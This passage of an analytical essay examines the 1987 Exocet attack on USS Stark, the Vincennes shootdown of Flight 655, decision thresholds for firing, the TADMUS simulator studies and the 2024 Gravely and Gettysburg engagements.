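The last two rows support automatic fire. Six to 12 seconds is long enough for a gun that fires 50 rounds a second to engage a missile, but too short for a sailor to see a symbol on a screen, tell an officer and wait for an order. An alert operator with his hand on the firing control might have fired in time in manual mode, but Stark's Phalanx operator had left the CIC.

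The rest of the table gives less support to the claim that the crew had no time. Phalanx was in standby, so it had power and reportedly needed only five seconds to fire its first shot. The crew could have switched it to automatic as late as about 20 seconds before the hit, which left them nearly two minutes after the first launch to decide.

The crew could also have fired chaff. Arming the launchers took 45 seconds, and the cloud needed a few more to form. The watch would have had 35 to 50 seconds to spare if it had recognised the missile coming over the horizon, and almost a minute and a half if an officer had understood what the lookout saw at the moment of launch. The electronic warfare operator asked to arm the launchers at about 2108 and had them ready seconds before the first missile hit, but nobody used the firing controls, which were in the CIC.

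The Naval Institute thought that chaff could have been effective even if the crew fired it very late. In theory there was still time to use it against the second missile, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the first hit knocked out the ship's electronics, so the crew may have had less chance of doing this than the timing suggests.

The crew had more time to respond to the first missile than early accounts suggested. In the first week the Pentagon thought the pilot had fired from 11 or 12 miles, which would have given the crew only about 70 seconds. The unnamed officials therefore considered Phalanx the ship's only realistic defence. "There's not enough time," one said of chaff and jamming. At the distance Sharp gave for the first launch, the crew had about twice as long, so the officials' reason for ruling out everything except Phalanx does not hold for the first missile.

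These figures don't include the time a crew needs to decide that a warning is real. The Naval Institute wrote that the air-search radar and the ESM receiver should both have detected the Exocets, but neither of the two ESM operators saw a missile warning. It suggested that the receiver's library of known signals might have been flawed or out of date, a problem the Navy had admitted. Without an electronic warning, the crew could judge the threat only from the aircraft's behaviour and a light on the horizon.

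### Whether this gun could have hit the missiles

The missiles came from about 330 degrees relative, or 30 degrees to the left of the bow. A frigate of Stark's class carries its Phalanx gun towards the stern, behind the ship's structure. The Naval Institute placed 330 degrees near the limit of the gun's arc and thought the missiles could have flown in along the edge of its blind zone. If they did, the gun might have tracked them but been unable to fire, even in automatic mode.

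The bearing is uncertain. Sharp gave it as approximately 270 degrees true with the ship on a course of 300, which is about 30 degrees to the left of the bow. But in two radio calls, Stark's operator told the pilot that the ship bore 078 and then 076 degrees from him. Those bearings put the aircraft 42 to 44 degrees to the left of the bow, further from the blind zone. The operator may have been reading out approximate figures, and the missiles need not have come in on the aircraft's bearing at that moment. Still, near the edge of a blind arc, a difference of 12 degrees could decide whether the gun can shoot.

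A turn to starboard would have removed the doubt. Even at one degree a second, Stark could have put the missiles directly on its port side in a minute, but it held its course throughout. Phalanx cannot steer the ship, so an officer would have had to order the turn whatever the gun's setting.

The gun had also intermittently failed one of its operability tests. Technicians later traced the failures to a wrongly connected wire in the elevation resolver circuit, which helps measure how high the gun is pointing. The fault was still there when Stark sailed on 17 May. Brindel and the head of his combat systems department knew about the failed tests but did not file a casualty report, the message used to notify the Navy of defective equipment. Brindel's reasons were that he had heard the gun would work in "Battle Short", a mode that bypasses protective cut-outs, and that a replacement was on order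 for the component they believed was at fault.

In the week of the attack, unnamed Navy technicians claimed that the frigate had left port needing an unavailable computer part for its Phalanx. An official told the Los Angeles Times that he had no evidence for this, and that the ship's readiness report that Sunday had mentioned no problem with the gun. Sharp's findings suggest that the technicians were at least partly right, since a part was on order, and that the readiness report was a poor guide to the gun's condition.

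Calibration was overdue as well. Crews check the gun's aim by firing a short burst, and the maintenance card seems to have required this about once a month. Stark's crew had last done it on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack. Sharp found that the crew wrongly believed they could fire the gun for calibration only in an approved gunnery area.

None of this proves that Phalanx would have failed. An intermittent fault might not have occurred during the attack, and the Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was inoperable. One Los Angeles Times source was sure the gun would have worked if the crew had "flipped the switch to automatic", though he would not say it was fully functional in every mode. He spoke within a week of the attack, before Sharp's formal hearings began.

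There is no sign that the gun ever detected the missiles, but whether that suggests a defect depends on its setting. Investigators were initially puzzled because Brindel had said the gun was in manual, and a failure to detect the missiles in that setting would suggest a serious defect. But Sharp found that it was in standby. The Naval Institute believed that Phalanx searches for targets even in standby, which would leave the failure unexplained. Naval Gazing, however, describes standby as a way to warm the system up. If the gun does not search in standby, the lack of detection is expected and is not evidence of how the gun would have performed in automatic.

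The gun would also have had to stop both missiles. After stopping the first, it would have had 8 to 24 seconds before the second came into range, which was probably enough time to change targets.

Some invented numbers show how these doubts combine. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that the missiles were outside the blind zone, an 80 per cent chance that the gun was working properly, and a 70 per cent chance of destroying each missile. The chance of stopping both is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20 per cent. Turning the ship to bring the missiles out of the blind zone would have doubled that to about 40 per cent. The true figures could be much higher or lower. But if the missiles were as near the blind zone as the Naval Institute thought, switching the gun to automatic without turning the ship could easily have failed.

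### Why crews kept Phalanx out of automatic

Brindel feared that the gun might shoot at harmless aircraft in automatic mode. An industry source disputed this, saying the crew could program the gun in any mode to look only for targets moving "at the speed of a rocket". Pentagon officials refused to discuss whether Stark's gun could distinguish targets this way.

A speed filter would have helped with some aircraft and not others. Mach 0.9 is about 595 knots at sea level. Helicopters are far slower, and an airliner climbs at 350 to 370 knots. A fighter flying low and fast can come much closer to a missile's speed, and Brindel's crew saw fighters every day.

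Two accidents after the attack on Stark gave captains more reason for caution. In October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone. By the usual account, the gun destroyed the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. That account implies that the gun was selecting targets automatically, but it does not establish which mode the gun was in, and an operator could have kept it firing.

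The second accident happened in February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq fired a Silkworm missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, whose crew launched chaff. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, a few miles away, fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the battleship without killing anyone. Accounts usually say Jarrett's gun was in an automatic target-acquisition mode. The evidence that the gun acted by itself is therefore stronger than for El Paso, though acquiring a target automatically is not quite the same as firing without a command.

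The industry source was probably too confident about filtering targets by speed, since the guns fired at falling wreckage and a cloud of chaff, neither of which moves like a missile. Both guns also hit friendly ships in the line of fire, which shows that the danger extends beyond the target.

Stark's situation on 17 May was safer than either of these. The ship was alone on a picket station, with no other American ship nearby that a stray burst was likely to hit. At 2102 the radar operator expected the Iraqi aircraft to pass four miles away, about twice the distance at which Phalanx opens fire. If the aircraft had held its course, an automatic gun should not have fired at it. Leaving the gun in automatic for a whole patrol, with aircraft passing daily, would have been much riskier than using that mode for the ten minutes in which a known missile carrier was approaching.

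### Automation, a decision or the minutes before launch

It is misleading to attribute the loss to a lack of automatic defence, because Stark had an automatic weapon. Nobody had decided to switch it on, although there was enough time to do so even after the first launch.

Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that a safeguard is of little use if it depends on the watch noticing what it has missed. A gun left in automatic since the ship sailed would not have depended on Moncrief or the missing technician, which is the best reason to think that automatic fire might have saved the ship. But the gun would have been "operator-supervised" only in name, because with the technician gone no operator would have been ready to stop it, and the ship's officers did not know what mode it was in.

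The minutes before the launch mattered more than the setting of the Phalanx gun. The aircraft appeared on Stark's radar nine minutes before it fired its first missile. In that time the crew could have called the pilot and locked a radar onto him, which might have prevented the attack, although nobody can be sure he would have heeded the warnings. They could also have armed the chaff and turned the ship, which would have helped if he had fired anyway. One of the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times thought a crew expecting an attack should shoot down the aircraft before it could fire. "We do not want to fight a missile," he said. Few captains could have done that to an Iraqi aircraft in May 1987, but he was right that acting earlier was better than relying on Phalanx.

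Brindel could have combined the two approaches in a standing order to turn the ship and put Phalanx on automatic whenever an aircraft able to carry Exocets came within 38 miles, the missile's nominal range. The Iraqi aircraft was 43 miles away at about 2103 and 32.5 miles away at about 2105, so the order would have applied at about 2104, three minutes before the first launch. The watch could have acted on the range the radar operator was already reading, without having to decide whether the pilot was hostile. Someone would still have had to reach the gun's controls, and at 2104 the senior technician was sending a sailor to look for the man who operated them.

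## Did the lesson of Stark make the Vincennes shootdown more likely?

The Navy's response to the attack on Stark plausibly contributed to the Vincennes shootdown, but there is little direct evidence that Stark affected the decision to fire on Flight 655. Stark's watch waited too long to act against an attacking aircraft, and commanders revised the rules of engagement as a result. Less than fourteen months after the attack, the crew of Vincennes fired at a harmless aircraft under the revised rules.

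### What changed after the attack on Stark

In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Admiral Crowe wrote that commanders in the Gulf received revised rules "as a result" of the attack on Stark. The revision clarified their authority to act once an aircraft or vessel showed hostile intent. It stressed that they did not have to be shot at first and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people. This responsibility may have mattered more than the authority, because a captain can decline to use permission to fire, but if he holds fire and his ship is hit, he has failed in a clear duty to protect it.

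On 8 September 1987, the Joint Chiefs also reissued a notice to airmen, an official warning to pilots. It told pilots over the Gulf to listen on a distress frequency and be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions. Those who did not reply, or who flew in a threatening way, could be at risk from American defensive measures. The State Department and the International Civil Aviation Organization both reported that the notice had gone to Iran's government. Crowe wrote that people in the Gulf had generally accepted these practices "despite some grumbling", but that few airlines had changed their routes.

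The airlines had some reason to complain, because a pilot could be in danger whether he obeyed a warship or ignored it. On 8 June 1988, the crew of USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight almost continuously while it was landing at Dubai. The pilot acknowledged the ship and turned as directed, which immediately caused a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally and the American embassy apologised.

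The local order to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" is harder to trace to Stark. It appeared in an air-defence message dated 14 May 1988, almost a year after the attack on Stark but less than four weeks after the fighting with Iran on 18 April. Since an Iraqi aircraft had hit Stark, the April fighting more naturally explains an order about Iran. However, the message had the serial number 002, so there was probably an earlier version, which may have contained the same instruction.

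On 3 July the crew of Vincennes applied some form of the "assumed enemy" label to three Iranian aircraft (a patrol aircraft, Flight 655 and a C-130 transport) within about seven minutes. None of them attacked. When General Crist moved to correct the order, he put "all" in quotation marks, which suggests he objected to how sweeping it was. He also wrote about the criteria for identifying an aircraft as commercial, but censors removed most of that sentence.

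The label did not authorise anyone to shoot, since a captain still needed positive identification or hostile behaviour before he could fire. But Crowe blurred the distinction in his endorsement six weeks later. He called the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile" instead of "unknown assumed enemy", and argued that Rogers had to treat a possible hostile in the same way as an F-14. Men in the middle of a gun battle could easily have blurred the two terms as well.

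### How sure a captain should be before firing

A simple decision rule shows why making misses rarer tends to make false alarms more common. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking. Let L_miss be the loss if the captain holds fire against an attacker, and L_false the loss if he fires at something harmless. The expected loss from holding fire is *p* × L_miss, and the expected loss from firing is (1 − *p*) × L_false. Firing is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which works out as:

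*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The table applies this to lives lost. The 400 deaths are an assumed worst case in which an attack kills the whole crew of a cruiser.

| Deaths if he fires at a harmless aircraft | Deaths if he holds fire against an attacker | Fire if the probability of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 290 (the airliner) | 37 (as on Stark) | 0.89 |
| 290 (the airliner) | 400 (a cruiser's crew) | 0.42 |
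| 2 (the crew of an F-14) | 37 (as on Stark) | 0.05 |

If a captain expects losses like those on Stark, he should be almost 90 per cent sure before he fires at what might be an airliner. If he fears losing everyone aboard, he should fire even when the aircraft is more likely harmless than hostile. The second threshold is probably too low for 3 July, because two Exocets killed fewer than a fifth of the people on Stark, a much smaller ship. But a captain who had just studied what happened to Stark could easily have feared more than 37 deaths.

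The mistaken F-14 label made an attack seem more likely, but the last row shows that, more seriously, it also made firing in error seem much less harmful, since at worst it would kill two Iranian airmen. If only lives counted, a captain who was certain that the aircraft was a fighter would need just a 5 per cent chance of attack to justify firing.

A small doubt about the F-14 label should therefore have mattered a lot. Suppose Rogers had thought that, if the aircraft was harmless, there was a one in ten chance it was an airliner and a nine in ten chance it was an F-14. The average loss from a mistaken shot would then be 0.1 × 290 + 0.9 × 2, or about 31 lives, and the threshold would rise from 5 to 45 per cent. (If he feared 400 deaths on his own ship, the threshold would still be only 7 per cent.) This is a better argument for checking the "possible COMAIR" call than any general advice to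 be cautious.

The rule leaves out several things that matter to a captain:

- **Politics.** The harmless alternative on Stark was an Iraqi fighter with one pilot. Counting only lives, Lieutenant Moncrief should have fired if the chance of an attack was above 1/38, or about 3 per cent. Few American commanders would have accepted that in May 1987, given the political cost.
- **Whose lives they are.** The rules made defending the ship a captain's primary responsibility. If he counts his own sailors' lives double, the threshold in the first row falls from 0.89 to 0.80.
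- **The chance that firing fails.** If a shot would stop only 70 per cent of attacks but would always destroy an airliner, the threshold in the second row rises from 0.42 to 0.51. If the missile is equally likely to miss either target, the threshold doesn't change.
- **Waiting.** A captain can often hold fire for another minute and learn more, at the price of a smaller chance of defending the ship. Rogers did this at 20 miles.

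### Expectation and evidence

The captain's decision depends on his estimate of *p* as well as on the threshold. That estimate depends on how likely he thought an attack was before the aircraft appeared, which statisticians call the prior probability. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is from an attacker than from a harmless aircraft.

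Suppose a captain uses the threshold of 0.42, or odds of about 0.73 to 1. If he starts by assuming that one approaching aircraft in 100 is an attacker, he should fire only on evidence at least 72 times more likely to come from an attacker than from a harmless aircraft. If he starts at one in five, evidence three times more likely is enough. These starting estimates are invented, but they show how two captains with the same rules and radar picture could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

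The attack on Stark could have influenced Rogers in this way without any change to the rules. Stark's watch had expected a harmless pass, and every crew that came to the Gulf afterwards knew what had followed. But the attack was weak evidence about Iran. An Iraqi pilot had hit an American ship by mistake, which gave little reason to expect a deliberate attack by an Iranian pilot. The fighting on 18 April was much better evidence, because eleven Iranian F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas that day.

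The "assumed enemy" label, by contrast, should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether an aircraft was hostile, because crews had to apply it to every aircraft from Iran, airliners and attackers alike. It instead shifted the burden of proof. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came.

A navy that wants to miss fewer attacks can lower its threshold for firing or improve its evidence. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a crew combines all it knows about an aircraft into one suspicion score and fires if the score is above a cut-off. Scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless aircraft and 1 for attackers. Better evidence raises the attackers' average to 3.

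| | Attackers missed | Harmless aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence, cut-off at 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Weak evidence, cut-off lowered to −0.5 | 7% | 69% |
| Better evidence, cut-off at 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Real crews fire on harmless aircraft far less often than this, but the same pattern applies. Lowering the cut-off prevents most of the misses but more than doubles the false alarms, while better evidence prevents just as many misses and also reduces the false alarms.

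After Stark, the Navy's revised rules encouraged captains to fire sooner, and its notice to airmen was an attempt to get them better evidence. A pilot who answered a ship's call could show that he was harmless, but this worked only if pilots were listening and knew which aircraft the ship was calling. Headquarters did not send commercial flight information to ships in the Gulf until 28 June 1988, more than nine months after the notice and five days before the shootdown.

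Several of Fogarty's recommendations would have given crews better evidence. He wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because a crew was unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. Controllers had assigned Flight 655 to 14,000 feet. He also suggested that some of the target drones in missile exercises should fly like airliners and send civil transponder codes, so that crews could practise holding fire. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

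Crews could also have made better use of the evidence they already had. Crowe played down the Mode II report by noting that the Iranian F-4s threatening American ships on 18 April had not answered in any transponder mode all day. But if the most recent Iranian attackers had sent no replies, a steady Mode III reply was at least weak evidence that this aircraft was different.

### Whether Stark influenced the decision to fire

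The best evidence that the lesson of Stark made the shootdown more likely is in Fogarty's opinions. He included Stark among the 16 main grounds for Rogers's decision, and he described "the thought of the Stark incident" as one of the human factors that anyone judging the decision had to consider.

However, Fogarty also compiled a list of what Rogers himself remembered considering. It too has 16 items, most of them with page references to his testimony, and Stark is not one of them. The items include the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian fighters that flew on 18 April, the holiday warning and the unanswered calls. Stark is also missing from the additional reasons that Rogers's air-defence adviser gave, and from the three that Rear Admiral Less gave for agreeing to the shot. Fogarty does not give a source for the point about Stark. He may have heard it in testimony that he did not cite, or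 he may have reasonably guessed that any captain in the Gulf would be thinking of Stark.

Crowe's endorsement shows that Stark led to the revised rules, but not that the revised rules led Rogers to fire. A later U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement also links Stark to the revision, but its wording is so close to Crowe's that it probably comes from him and should not count as separate confirmation.

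Concern for his career may also have influenced Rogers. The attack on Stark had ended the careers of her captain and TAO, so every captain in the Gulf knew that missing an attack could end his own. The response to the Vincennes false alarm was much milder. Crist issued one administrative censure, and in a memorandum released with Fogarty's report, the defence secretary directed him to withdraw it. Rogers could not have known that he would escape punishment, and nobody has shown that he was thinking about his career. But a captain who later compared the two cases would have had good reason to fear missing an attack more than firing on a false alarm.

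### What the rules can explain

The strongest objection to blaming the lesson of Stark is that Sides operated under the same rules, and Commander Carlson held fire on the same aircraft. He knew what the rules allowed, and told David Evans, in the 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute, that commanders "did not have to wait for the enemy to fire" and had some discretion. He was talking about the gunboats, but he did not read the rules as an instruction to shoot.

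This shows that the revised rules were not enough on their own to cause the shootdown. They could still have made it more likely in combination with other things. Suppose the revision had doubled the chance that a captain in Carlson's position would fire, from 2 to 4 per cent. He would still have held fire 96 times out of 100, so his holding fire on this one occasion is almost no evidence about whether the chance had doubled. Carlson was also in much less danger than Rogers and had not heard that the aircraft was descending.

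The other ships' record is more informative. Fogarty mentions no case in which any of the 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown led a crew to fire. Seven of the challenges in the last two weeks or so were to Iranian F-14s, and on 2 July USS Halsey warned away an F-14 that seemed threatening. Most crews could evidently apply the revised rules to real Iranian fighters without shooting at them. But as far as Fogarty records, those crews were not in a gun battle at the time. The rules may have been safe enough in ordinary conditions but dangerous when a crew was also fighting surface vessels and receiving false reports.

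Fogarty's figures cover only one month, all of it after the revision, so they can't show whether the revision made crews quicker to act. Comparing how often crews came close to firing on harmless aircraft before and after it would help answer that.

It is also doubtful that the old rules would have stopped Rogers. The order not to absorb a first attack and the warning about suicide craft both predated the attack on Stark, and Rear Admiral Sharp concluded that the existing rules had allowed Stark's crew to defend the ship. If he was right, they would also have allowed Rogers to fire at what he believed was an F-14 diving towards him. On Sharp's account, the revision gave captains little new authority, so it could have made the shootdown more likely mainly by changing what they felt they were expected to do.

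The rules changed again after the fighting in April 1988. Cox writes that President Reagan then allowed Navy ships to engage Iranian warships in the act of attacking neutral merchant ships. Until then, Navy ships could only manoeuvre aggressively to deter such attacks, and could fire only in self-defence or if they perceived hostile intent towards an American ship. The new authority did not cover aircraft, and Rogers justified firing on the gunboats as self-defence. But the change committed the Navy more deeply to protecting merchant shipping, and Vincennes had gone north that morning because of gunboats near merchant ships. The rules that Fogarty quoted came mostly from a message that Crist's headquarters sent on 23 May 1988, so by July the lessons of Stark could no longer be separated from those of April.

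The attack on Stark probably made a mistaken shot somewhat more likely, mainly by changing what captains expected and feared. The April fighting better explains why the crew of Vincennes expected an attack from Iran in particular. Neither event explains why Rogers was told that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing.

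## What experiments and later naval engagements add

Stark, Vincennes and Sides differed in crew, equipment, workload and danger, so comparing them cannot show how much any one of these mattered. In a simulator, researchers can present every team with the same aircraft and change only the display or the training. Later engagements at sea are harder to interpret than simulator experiments, but they involve real missiles and mistakes.

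The Navy ran its main experiments of this kind under Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme it set up after the Vincennes shootdown. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, trace the programme to a congressional investigation that suggested emotional stress may have contributed to the shootdown.

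### How Aegis officers recognise a threat

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied what decisions air-defence officers on an Aegis cruiser made, which cues they used and how they reasoned. Morrison's team, which built on this research, reports that when officers were working out what was going on, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved feature matching, which means comparing events with ones they had met before. Another 12 per cent involved building a new story to explain what they saw. When officers chose what to do, they picked a tactic they recognised as fitting the rules of engagement in 94 per cent of cases and worked out an approach from past experience in the other 6 per cent.

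So these officers seldom compared options. Once they had decided what a contact was, the response mostly followed, so a wrong identification could lead straight to a wrong action. This makes the scenario fulfilment aboard Vincennes less strange, because the information coordinator was matching events to a pattern, as such officers normally do, but the pattern was wrong.

The counts support the case for training, since an officer can only match patterns he has met. A crew that has practised mainly against attackers has few memories of an airliner climbing out of a military airfield, which is a good reason to adopt Fogarty's idea of flying some target drones like airliners. But we can't tell from the counts how often the officers were right, or whether slower reasoning would have worked better in the few minutes they had.

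Morrison and colleagues also describe simulator tests of experienced officers using the Navy's existing displays. Some officers mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attached past events to the wrong contact. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later, and others judged a contact by old intelligence or by what an unrelated aircraft had done.

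This list closely matches what went wrong on Vincennes and is probably the best independent support for the view that displays and circumstances misled a competent crew. Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so officers can evidently make these errors without fearing for their lives. But the researchers knew the Vincennes case and had reason to look for the same errors, which makes the match less surprising. They also don't say how often officers made each error.

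### Two simulator experiments

The TADMUS researchers designed a prototype display so that officers had less to remember. It plotted a contact's height against its distance from the ship, and showed the contact's past track and the range of both the contact's weapons and the ship's. It also listed the actions that the ship's orders called for and when to take them. One panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, and the assumptions behind that assessment. The published design, slightly later than the version they tested, added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested in 1988.

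Morrison's team tested the display alone. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes their plan to combine it with training in the programme's last phase. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, by Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), describes the resulting experiment.

| | Display alone | Display and training |
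|---|---|---|
| Participants | Eight expert Navy teams, with the emphasis on the captain and TAO | 96 Navy officers on a training course, in 16 teams of six |
| Comparison | Each team ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without | Eight teams had the prototype and special training; eight had the usual equipment and training |
| Scenarios | Four peacekeeping missions, with many contacts and little time | Four air-defence scenarios of 30 minutes each |
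| Measures | Critical contacts identified, actions taken under the rules of engagement, voice traffic | Accuracy and timing of actions, teamwork ratings, perceived workload |
| Main result | Earlier recognition of critical contacts and more timely defence | Better decision-making |

In the display experiment, the researchers stopped to ask each captain and TAO which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat.

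The teams using the prototype talked less and had less need to clarify an aircraft's speed, height or IFF response. That might have helped on Vincennes, where Captain Rogers got the airliner's altitude by word of mouth.

The statistical evidence for the drop in spoken sensor reports is weaker than it looks. The researchers report *t*(15) = 2.16, just above the usual threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 paired observations, but only eight teams took part, and two observations from the same team are not independent. With one observation per team, there would be seven degrees of freedom and the threshold would rise to 2.36. Averaging each team's results could also change *t*, so the effect may still be real.

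A bigger limitation is that none of the performance measures counted shots at harmless aircraft. The prototype made teams more likely to defend themselves but did not change how many contacts they warned or illuminated. Officers gave the panel of evidence for and against high ratings as a way to avoid hitting friendly or neutral craft, but that was only their opinion. The Navy started the programme because Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker, but this experiment gives better evidence about how to prevent a failure to respond to a real attack, as happened on Stark.

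The combined experiment came closer to the conditions on Vincennes. Each team had a captain, a TAO, an air defence coordinator, an information coordinator, an identification supervisor and an electronic warfare supervisor. Reports passed up a chain much like the one through which Rogers heard about the F-14. Officers in the trained teams took courses on decision-making and teamwork, practised on two extra scenarios, and learned to review their own performance. The captain and TAO each had a prototype display.

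Johnston and colleagues report that an analysis of this experiment found better decision-making in the teams with the training and the display. They also write that the TADMUS research as a whole improved performance and reduced mental effort. The experiment favours combining the training and the display, but its design cannot show how much each contributed. That would have required two more groups, one with only the training and one with only the display.

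The captain and TAO in an ordinary team also shared a single workstation, so some of the other teams' advantage may have come from giving each officer a screen. The researchers could not assign officers to the groups at random, though they tried to balance specialties. With eight teams in each group, a difference must be about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate but useful effect, and any effect it did detect is likely to look larger than it is.

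The participants were officers with an average of 9.6 years of service, and all had spent at least 48 hours on the simulator. But they were students whom the researchers had put into teams, rather than a ship's regular crew. Officers who have stood watch together for months might communicate better, or might trust each other too readily, as Rogers's air-defence adviser did.

The simulated aircraft did not react to the teams' actions, so the experiment could not test whether an early radio call or radar lock makes a pilot turn away, which mattered on both Stark and Sides. The main performance scores also covered only military aircraft. A team that recognised every fighter promptly would have scored well even if it had been too quick to suspect airliners.

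Neither experiment tested what officers do when the display is wrong. The designers meant the prototype to present data the ship already had and leave the decisions to people. Some officers still asked for a way to override its threat assessments, so they did not intend to defer to it completely. But their willingness to override it in a simulator does not show whether they would notice its mistakes in combat.

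### USS Gravely and the last line of defence

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the region, announced the interception without saying which weapon the ship had used or how close the missile had come. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon, CNN) reported that the ship had used its Phalanx gun and that the missile came as close as one mile. According to *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024), a senior official confirmed this anonymously but would not say why the ship had needed the gun.

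Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 km/h. That is about the speed of an Exocet, so with the missile one nautical mile away, Gravely's crew had the same six seconds as Stark's. According to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, which would leave over 40 seconds.

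Gravely's Phalanx apparently stopped a real missile, which Stark's did not. This strengthens the case for a last layer of defence that can fire within seconds. However, Lendon reports that the modern gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, compared with the 3,000 reported for Stark's, so the comparison slightly overstates what the older weapon could do.

The engagement is weaker evidence for automatic fire. The public accounts describe Phalanx as an automated system but do not specify which mode the gun was in. An operator could have fired it in manual mode, especially if the gun had been tracking the missile for some seconds.

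One success is also very weak evidence of reliability. A gun that stopped only one missile in 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of stopping the first one. It is unclear how the missile got past the ship's longer-range weapons. The crew may have fired an interceptor and missed, detected the threat late, or held fire for some other reason. In the last two cases, the gun could have compensated for a crew mistake or a radar weakness.

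Gravely's crew also had good reason to expect an attack, because the Houthis had already fired dozens of drones and missiles at ships in the area. Both crew readiness and equipment had changed since 1987, so the engagement can't show that Stark's gun would have saved the ship if Stark's watch had been operating it.

### USS Gettysburg and an American jet

Less than eleven months later, an American cruiser in the same sea made the opposite error. Early on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, fired SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Both men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. According to the investigation, quoted in The Aviationist's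 *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the team in the CIC had mistaken the jets for enemy cruise missiles.

The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The crew therefore had much more reason to expect missiles than Stark's crew did.

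The Navy's heavily redacted investigation report, released in December 2025, found serious faults in the equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system that failed intermittently in several ways, sometimes showing old data and sometimes failing to display a friendly aircraft's reply. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The airborne early warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

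The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the CIC changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". Yet the investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown them the aircraft were friendly. Speed was presumably one of these, since a jet coming in to land on a carrier flies far more slowly than a cruise missile.

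The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew did not help plan that day's mission. The air wing's plan for air defence did not reach every unit, and the commander responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators were hardest on the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. They also faulted the lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the people around him did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that people across the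 strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Carlson had told investigators much the same about Sides and Vincennes in 1988.

After the first shot, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer on the strike group's staff, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, by which time an order could no longer have protected either jet. The investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, but he had only about a minute after the first to realise what had happened and give the order.

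The judgement on Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, is severe compared with Crowe's view in 1988 that Rogers had no other "prudent or responsible course". One reason may be that Gettysburg had more ways of recognising its own side's jets than Vincennes had of recognising an airliner. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says he was relieved of his post, but The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour, and the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records a handover almost two years after he took command. The Navy has not disclosed any punishments, so his departure is weak evidence about blame.

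### Training or equipment on Gettysburg

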